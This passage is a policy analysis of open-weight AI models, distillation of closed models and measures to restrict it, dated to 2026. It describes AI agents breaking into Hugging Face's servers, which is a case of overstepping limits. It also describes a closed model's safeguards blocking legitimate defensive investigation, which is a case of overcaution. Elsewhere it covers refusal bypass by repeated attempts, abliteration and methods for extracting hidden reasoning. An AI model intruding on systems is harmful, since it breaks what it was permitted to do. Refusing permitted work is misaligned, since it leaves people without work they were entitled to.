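The true lag may be longer than Epoch AI estimates. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models. DeepSeek's estimate is the least independent, though a company has no obvious reason to say it is behind.

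The lag also varies by task, which a single index doesn't show. In July 2026, the US start-up Thinking Machines compiled scores for open and closed models, many of them reported by the models' own developers. On that year's AIME problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99.2% and the best closed models 99.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a hard programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions, the best open model in the comparison scored 57.0% and the best closed one 77.3%. Kimi K3, released that month, was only five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. But when AISI and its US counterpart tested K3 on offensive hacking, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

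### A new model that borrowed its first examples

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made limited use of other developers' models. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. The company pretrained Inkling itself on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then fine-tuned it on examples written by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to give reinforcement learning a starting point. Thinking Machines says this fine-tuning used a small fraction of the compute, and that most of the rest of post-training went into reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts. The company also largely followed DeepSeek-V3's published design for splitting the model into specialized parts.

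By the usual formula, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion). At the H800 speed and price assumed earlier for the Qwen model, that would take about 12 million chip-hours and cost about $25 million. Thinking Machines used much faster chips and has not published its costs, so these figures are only a rough guide. But the company clearly still had to do nearly all of the expensive work after borrowing examples. Inkling's pretraining alone used over ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

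Inkling performed about as well as Kimi K2.5, which was then almost six months old. Inkling scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and K2.5 scored 29.4%, and they were within a point of each other on graduate-level science and on fixing software bugs. Inkling did better on command-line tasks, scoring 63.8% to K2.5's 51.3%. Thinking Machines concedes that Inkling isn't the strongest model available, even among open ones, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) says the company is concentrating on models that customers can adapt. Inkling therefore doesn't show how close to the frontier a new developer could get.

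It does show that distillation no longer requires an account with a closed provider. Anyone can run K2.5 on their own chips and collect as many answers as they like, with no access log for anyone to examine. If Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic and the US agencies allege, a developer using K2.5 as a teacher may indirectly get some of the benefit. Thinking Machines recommends its smaller model, Inkling-Small, for generating training data, among other uses. The company has since released that model's weights too, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), so other developers can use it as a teacher in turn.

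### A coding product on a Chinese base

Cursor, a US company that sells an AI-assisted code editor, saved much more by starting from finished weights. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its research team compared several base models on knowledge of code, ability to keep track of a program's state and how well they would run in the product. The team chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters.

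Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly code. It did most of this on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the context length to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. It then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using the same tools and software that customers use. It rewarded style and communication as well as correct code, and penalized wasted effort. Having the weights also let Cursor make the model faster by adding components that predict several tokens at once. It trained these to match the main model's exact token probabilities.

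The finished model, Composer 2, scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on a multilingual bug-fixing test. Cursor calls this frontier-level performance in coding. Cursor ran the tests itself, and outsiders can't check the score on its main benchmark, which comes from its own engineers' work. Cursor built Composer 2 to specialize in coding, so the results are little evidence of how it would do in other subjects.

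The team did not publish the cost of its own training, but the saving is easier to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 6.5 million chip-hours and $13 million under the same assumptions as before. Moonshot's experiments to develop it probably cost several times more. Moonshot also saved compute by building on an existing model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, it trained its earlier Kimi K2 base on about 15 trillion more tokens. By the usual formula, this additional training used only half the total compute.

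Cursor isn't an excluded developer, and it trained on Nvidia's B300 chips, which many excluded developers could not buy. But it didn't need permission to download K2.5, and a company outside a consolidation regime could follow the same steps if it had the chips and staff.

### A Chinese military chatbot

The best-known military case involved much less work. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. The team started with an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters reported on the paper that November.

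That is very little training. Assuming 1,000 tokens per record, one pass over the data would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about nine hours on a single H800. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether the military was using ChatBIT. Fine-tuning on so little data could teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a useful answer, but it could not make up for the limits of a small, old base model.

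Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorized and the model outdated. Both replies were reasonable, but Meta had no way to enforce its license against a foreign army that already had the files. The case is good evidence that license terms don't stop a determined state, but not that Llama gave China a useful weapon. Chinese military researchers also have less reason to use American weights now that Chinese developers release stronger models.

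### The scale of reuse and the removal of safeguards

When Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, it counted more than 300 million downloads of its Qwen models and over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. These counts exaggerate the number of serious projects, since a derivative can be a compressed copy or a quick experiment, and one automated system can download the same file many times. But Muennighoff and colleagues, Guha and colleagues, and DeepSeek all used Qwen models as a base for their distillation experiments.

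People who adapt these models can also remove their safeguards, either through further training or by altering the weights directly, a method called abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". It also quotes Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, as saying that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Garraghan sells protection against these problems, but the number of listings is consistent with his claim.

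DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts. Developers differ in how hard they try to make their models refuse harmful requests. On FORTRESS, a set of disguised requests about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78% for refusing the harmful ones and V4-Pro scored 36%. But these scores apply to the models as released, and a developer can't monitor or repair copies that run elsewhere.

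### How far a frozen stock of models could go

Cursor and the ChatBIT team both built on models that another company had pretrained. If companies stopped releasing weights, developers like these would have no newer base models to build on. Companies can choose to keep their models closed. Epoch AI lists two of Alibaba's stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models, so a consolidation regime that barred them from frontier training would cut off most of the supply of new ones.

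Already published models would remain available, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The designers of a consolidation regime would therefore have to assume that every excluded developer has permanent access to the best open model released before the regime took effect. The danger depends on how much developers can improve an old base model with further training.

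DeepSeek has come closest to testing this. According to its release notes, it made V3.1 by extending the original V3 base model, then built V3.2 on V3.1. These two steps added about 1.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, an eighth of the original amount. DeepSeek put much of its other effort into reinforcement learning, which had cost under $300,000 for R1. For V3.2, it reports using more than a tenth as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. The scores and compute estimates below come from Epoch AI.

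| Model | Released | Total training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |

In less than a year, DeepSeek raised the score by 13 points with about a quarter more compute. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only eight points apart. DeepSeek's extra compute was about 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training counted only that extra compute, DeepSeek would fall slightly below it.

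The leaders still improved faster than DeepSeek. The May version of R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o3, the best US model at the time, and V3.2 was seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek then pretrained a larger base for V4. DeepSeek's gains may also overstate what an isolated developer could achieve, because the US agencies accuse it of distilling American models during the same period, and a developer limited to weights that had already been released would have no newer models to distill.

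Reinforcement learning also takes more training for each further gain. Thinking Machines found that Inkling's reasoning scores rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the training added about the same number of points. If each doubling added two points, a 10-point gain would take 32 times the starting amount of training, and a 20-point gain would take 1,024 times. The company saw no sign of a plateau in over 30 million attempts, so developers may run out of budget well before they reach the limits of the base model.

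Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. During Composer 2's training, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose, which Cursor takes as evidence that the model learned to solve new problems. Cursor also found that the base model affects the results. It gave three copies of a small Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards afterwards. An excluded developer could therefore improve an old base model considerably, especially in a field where the developer has good data and tasks that a program can check. It would probably still do worse than someone using the same methods on a newer base.

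Whether that is good enough depends on whether the frontier keeps advancing. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's score rose at about 12 points a year. Suppose open models are eight points behind when releases stop, and outsiders can gain six points a year by training the old models further. If the approved developers keep improving at OpenAI's pace, the gap grows to 14 points after one year and 20 after two. If the regime freezes the frontier instead, the outsiders close the gap in 16 months. The six points are invented, and gains from an old base would probably slow down. Even so, ending open releases does much more to preserve a lead than to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability.

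### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly accessed US models to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that distill. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Kratsios's post led to fears that Washington would ban open-weight models.

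*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 US start-ups, including the investor Y Combinator and the email provider Proton, warned that a ban on Chinese open weights would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

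The signatories argue that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models "without training one from scratch". They also expect open models to increase competition and give customers control over their own data. They concede that a developer loses control of its weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models are not inherently safer, since people can breach or misuse those too. They also say wide access lets more people find flaws and develop protections. They defend distillation as a common technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction.

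Their best example came from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers that month, the company's staff tried to investigate with a leading closed model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. This benefited the defenders, although a closed provider could have offered much the same by placing fewer restrictions on trusted investigators.

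Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and agreed that open weights widen access and help competition, at least in some uses. He disagreed that they make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily favors defenders. For example, he worries that capable models could soon help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while preparing a defense would take years. Anthropic wants tight controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

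Both sides have money at stake. David Sacks, who was by then no longer the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors that threaten its business. Amodei denied the accusation. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft rents them servers, and many of the start-ups depend on weights they could not afford to produce.

The disagreement about defenders is partly about timing. AISI regards the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A lag of four to seven months may be long enough to repair a lot of software, but it is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. The signatories' argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, and Amodei's is strongest for skills that have no quick defense.

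A US ban on Chinese weights would have done little to keep excluded developers from using them. It would have stopped Cursor from building its next product on Kimi, but a laboratory in another country could still have downloaded the same files. To prevent that, governments would have to stop the weights from being released, which in Moonshot's case would require China's cooperation. Mandatory testing of models developed abroad would also depend on foreign governments. Where a government can require testing, it has to happen before release, because nobody can withdraw a model that fails afterwards.

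## What happens when access to leading models is narrowed

The provider of a closed model can still decide who uses it and how much of its output they see, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Anthropic and OpenAI put tighter limits on both access and visible output during 2026. In November the US government also restricted the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. By then, at least one of those developers was behind schedule.

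### Account checks and hidden reasoning

A provider can start by checking who its customers are. After the first campaigns it reported, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had often used to gain access. This makes a false identity more expensive, but resellers can still replace banned accounts in bulk. Providers catch more distillers by sharing information, since a network that one company bans may turn up at another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do this, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They also need to agree on what to look for, because many customers distill with permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation.

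Providers also hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI did this with o1, and Anthropic has its models show summaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning behind them are very hard to train on.

Distillers can still collect useful material when a provider hides its model's reasoning. Customers receive the finished answer, which is enough for a distiller who only wants the model to grade something. When an agent works on a customer's computer, the provider has to send every command, so a distiller can record the agent's actions even without the thinking between them. Tom's Hardware also describes distillers who used other models to guess at the hidden reasoning. Such guesses may be good enough, since Muennighoff and colleagues improved a student model with reasoning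 traces, almost half of which ended in a wrong answer.

### The fall of up to 99%

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave "early evidence" that new methods had cut distillers' harvest of reasoning tokens (the text of Claude's hidden traces) by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic made the measurement on its own platform and that no independent auditor has checked it.

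The figure therefore leaves out ordinary answers, outputs from other companies' models and any effect on the models that distillers train. It also counts only the extraction that Anthropic recognizes, so the true fall is smaller if some distillers have learned to look like normal customers.

Anthropic's main change restricts what customers can do with earlier parts of a conversation. A customer's software normally sends the conversation back with each new request. A distiller could edit that history, or pass a new model's reasoning to an older Claude model with weaker safeguards, to get the reasoning written out. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic now stops API accounts created since 31 August from editing parts of the history. It also stops older models from reading newer models' reasoning.

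Anthropic also trained two classifiers, programs that look for direct or indirect attempts to extract the full reasoning. The company compares wording, timing and payment details across accounts, and says it sometimes bans a network of accounts within two hours of a campaign's start.

Even a 99% reduction can leave a distiller with useful data. A campaign that once collected a million full traces would now collect 10,000 to 100,000. Lambert says fine-tuning datasets have typically had on the order of a million prompts, so a developer that relied on Claude for most of its examples would notice the loss. But Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from only 59,000, so a developer interested in one skill might still get enough.

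The defenses cost Anthropic revenue. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the list prices used earlier, each trillion would have brought in $5 million to $25 million.

Measures against distillers also affect legitimate customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some developers had to change their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks. Anthropic says its filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but these can still be a large share of what the filters block. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller and the filters catch 90% of those. Out of a million requests, they would block 900 from distillers and, at a 0.1% error rate, 999 from everyone else. A low error rate may therefore not reassure a customer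 who is billed for a blocked request. Anthropic also concedes that it doesn't know how long the defenses will hold against new techniques.

### Outputs that make poor training data

A provider could also show its reasoning but alter it so that students learn less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. An ordinary language model picks its next token according to the probabilities p(a). Their method picks token a with a probability proportional to

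exp(log p(a) / τ + λ × Δ(a)),

where τ is the temperature. Δ(a) estimates how much worse a student would do at its task after training on that token, and λ sets how much weight the provider gives to this. The provider can't see the real student, so it calculates Δ with a small stand-in model.

For example, suppose τ is 1 and the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λ × Δ is 0 for the first token and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 48% and 52%. The model is now slightly more likely to produce the second token, which it originally rated less likely but which would harm a student trained on it. Over thousands of tokens, these small changes can make a trace poor training data while leaving it readable.

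In tests on mathematics problems, student models learned less from traces designed to resist distillation than from ordinary ones when the teacher was equally accurate. But raising λ, which strengthens the protection, also lowered the teacher's accuracy. A provider whose customers pay for the best answers can't give up much accuracy. The tests used small models, and a distiller could respond by, for example, having another model rewrite each trace before training on it. Hiding the traces protects them more reliably, but prevents customers from checking the reasoning.

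### Conversation logs

None of these measures stops a legitimate customer from selling logs of their conversations. The provider sees only ordinary use, because the sale takes place elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought such logs from third parties, and describes this as much harder to prevent than direct extraction.

The logs probably contain at most summaries of the reasoning. But they show what real users want done, and Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning dataset. A developer could take the prompts from a log and have an open-weight model answer them. Providers can forbid such sales in their terms, but they would have trouble detecting breaches.

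### Withholding the best model

The surest way to stop outsiders from distilling a model is to deny them access to it. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too dangerous, mainly for its hacking skills. The protection didn't last long in hacking. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cites an unnamed US developer's finding from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided to withhold its model only five months earlier.

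Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. If that is right, and GLM-5.3 does match the withheld model at building exploits, Zhipu may have achieved this by learning from weaker models that were on sale and doing the rest itself. But the comparison with the withheld model comes from a competitor and covers only this one skill.

The timing of releases also suggests that withholding a model has limited effect. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs. K3 still came within five points of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, so withholding Fable 5 would probably have made little difference to K3. Lambert also says the most useful model to distill from is often smaller and less obvious than the strongest one, so a provider might not think to withhold it.

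A simple formula shows how much time withholding can buy. If a provider withholds a model for w months and outsiders need c months to copy it once it is on sale, their lag is

min(w + c, s),

where s is the time they would need to reach the same level without it. IFP estimated that Chinese developers would trail by about 13 months without distillation. If copying takes five months, withholding a model for six months produces a lag of 11 months, and withholding it for more than eight gains nothing further. The formula also assumes that no other provider sells a model of the same quality in the meantime.

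A provider that withholds its best model earns nothing from it, while a competitor may sell one nearly as good. The provider could give access only to selected partners, but it would have to trust all of them. Mistral did this, and an employee of one customer leaked its Miqu model. If Anthropic trains the models it sells on the outputs of the one it withholds, outsiders can still copy some of the withheld model's skills through the models it sells.

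### What the US government has done

The White House stated its position in April 2026 in Michael Kratsios's memo NSTM-4. NPR's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) described the memo as a promise of tougher action. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or used distillation as grounds for adding a company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist.

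| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Memo NSTM-4 | Accuses foreign actors, mostly in China, of large-scale copying | Issued 23 April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House) | Has the government identify Chinese and Russian distillers and consider sanctions | Supporters still urging passage in mid-November |
| China FIREWALL Act (House) | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced 1 October |
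| Section 1651 of the Senate defense bill | Bars the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models or models derived from them | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centers | Requires licenses to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies | In effect since 19 November |

Among the bills, only the Model Theft Act targets the distillers themselves. Hansen (2026) supports it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* because she thinks it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. The threat of sanctions might deter a company that sells to Western customers, but the Entity List alone is unlikely to. Zhipu was already on the list when, according to Anthropic, it collected millions of Claude's answers in the summer of 2026. The two procurement measures would reduce what Chinese developers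 earn from distilled models but would not make those models harder to train.

David Sacks has suggested that the companies' own defenses may make government action on open models less urgent. That depends partly on whether every provider adopts such defenses. Anthropic warned that distillers would otherwise move to less protected services.

The Commerce Department's rule has more immediate force. It covers arrangements above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will consider requests case by case. The rule doesn't restrict API access, but it limits what developers can do with the answers they collect.

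Diplomacy has changed little. At their summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. In its account of that meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest US restrictions.

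### Would a cut-off be only a temporary setback?

Interconnected, a technology blog unconnected to Lambert's Interconnects, predicted in mid-2026 that an end to distillation would be a "temporary setback" for some Chinese developers. Its author had visited most of the leading Chinese developers and concluded that they distill mainly because they lack good data. China has no equivalent of the US companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and check training examples. One Chinese team had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. The author thinks building a data industry would be easy compared with making advanced chips, because a data business is cheap to start and demand would attract suppliers.

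The author expected independent developers such as Moonshot to suffer most, since large companies can draw on data from their other businesses. This part of the argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has attributed the largest distillation campaign it has reported to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi. ByteDance has an enormous amount of user data, but its founder acknowledged that giving up distillation had put the company behind. Videos and shopping records evidently don't supply worked examples of difficult reasoning.

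Open-weight teacher models are available immediately, and Lambert suggests they may be easier to distill from than closed ones. They most help developers who are well behind. Moonshot and Z.ai already make some of the strongest open models, so they have few better ones to learn from unless US companies release some. Developers in other countries may also lose access to Chinese teacher models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, though it is unclear how the rules would treat openly published weights.

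Developers can also rely more on their own reinforcement learning, as Beren recommends, but this takes chips, which the new rule makes scarcer. Buying Claude's answers let a developer use Anthropic's chips for part of the work. Without those answers, it has to do that work on its own chips, so restricting outputs and chips together probably hurts developers more than the sum of the two separate effects.

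The most direct evidence is a Reuters report citing anonymous people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, then hoped to release it by the end of the year. One of these people said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for this delay of a month or so. The chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

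Moonshot had been making a major release every six months. A person with knowledge of its operations said the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Another person familiar with the matter said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's development, but gave no figure. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

These accounts agree with what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He said that measures against distillation mostly affect the training that follows pretraining, and therefore the updates between flagship models, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships themselves. If he is right, providers' defenses cause shorter and earlier delays than chip controls do.

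Developers have also begun to adapt. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot responded to the defenses at Anthropic and OpenAI by distilling from Google's and Meta's models. Anthropic had warned of this displacement in October, only a few weeks before it appeared. So far the developers are still releasing models, although The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes their prospects as dire.

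Whether the setback is temporary depends partly on what "temporary" means. Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year on some index. A developer that loses three months once and then resumes the same pace stays three points further behind. If losing access to its teacher models also slows the developer to 10 points a year, the gap grows by another two points every year. Interconnected's argument covers only the first case. The strongest defenses date from August and September 2026, and a few months of delayed releases can't show which case applies.

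### One closed project

A consolidation regime could restrict access more than any provider has. If governments allowed only one frontier project and it had no outside customers, nobody could distill its models through an API. Moonshot apparently switched from one provider to another, and outsiders would lose that option too.

A closed project could also protect its weights more easily. A company with millions of customers has to let hundreds of gigabytes of text leave its servers each day. A closed project with 1,000 researchers who each need 100,000 words of output a day would have to let out only 0.6 gigabytes, at six bytes a word. If the project capped outgoing data at that level, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about four and a half years to copy a terabyte of weights.

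Having fewer targets also reduces the risk of theft. If four developers have equally good models and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights, the chance that a thief gets at least one set is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Merging the developers lowers the risk if the merged project's chance of losing its weights is below 59%. The real chances are unknown and would not be independent, since one spy agency might attack all four developers in the same way.

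In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) of the research group Forethought consider how merging Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) would affect security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from the government. But it would also signal to China that the United States considered the technology decisive, which might lead China to attack the project earlier and with more resources. They conclude that the overall effect on security is unclear. They think merging the projects would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate too much power in one organization.

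Governments could get much of the security benefit of a merger by requiring strict protection at several separate companies. That would leave more places to attack, but a successful thief might get only one company's methods. In a merged project, one well-placed insider could learn the best ideas of every former competitor, and an upload limit would do little to stop that person from passing them on from memory.

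Closing the project to customers would also give outsiders a stronger reason to train their own models, because many companies and governments that now rent a good model instead of building one would lose that option. Chan expects the performance gap between Chinese and US models to widen at first under the chip restrictions, but thinks the shift to domestic hardware could make China's industry less vulnerable over time. Interconnected suggests that allowing some distillation might help keep a competitor behind, since a student model that only copies its teacher has trouble surpassing it. It acknowledges that capable developers may surpass the teacher anyway.

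How dangerous this is depends on whether the regime can control chips abroad. A single Western project cannot do this by itself, so Chinese developers could still train on whatever chips they had, starting from older open models. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would set worldwide limits intended to prevent this. It would also stop frontier development, so it would not lead to a newer secret model that outsiders could steal.

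Even that agreement would be less effective against distillation from existing models. At the speeds assumed earlier, the 16 H100 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites could repeat DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers in about 54 hours, using less than a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft begins to monitor training. Pretraining V3 on the same chips would take 19 years. Inspectors could therefore prevent an outsider from secretly pretraining a new base model of that size, but would probably miss an outsider fine-tuning an old base model on a better model's answers. The draft's protection against distillation comes from the halt itself, which prevents the development of better models to distill from. A regime that let one approved project continue would have to keep the outputs of that project's newer models from everyone outside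 it, including the people the project was supposed to benefit.
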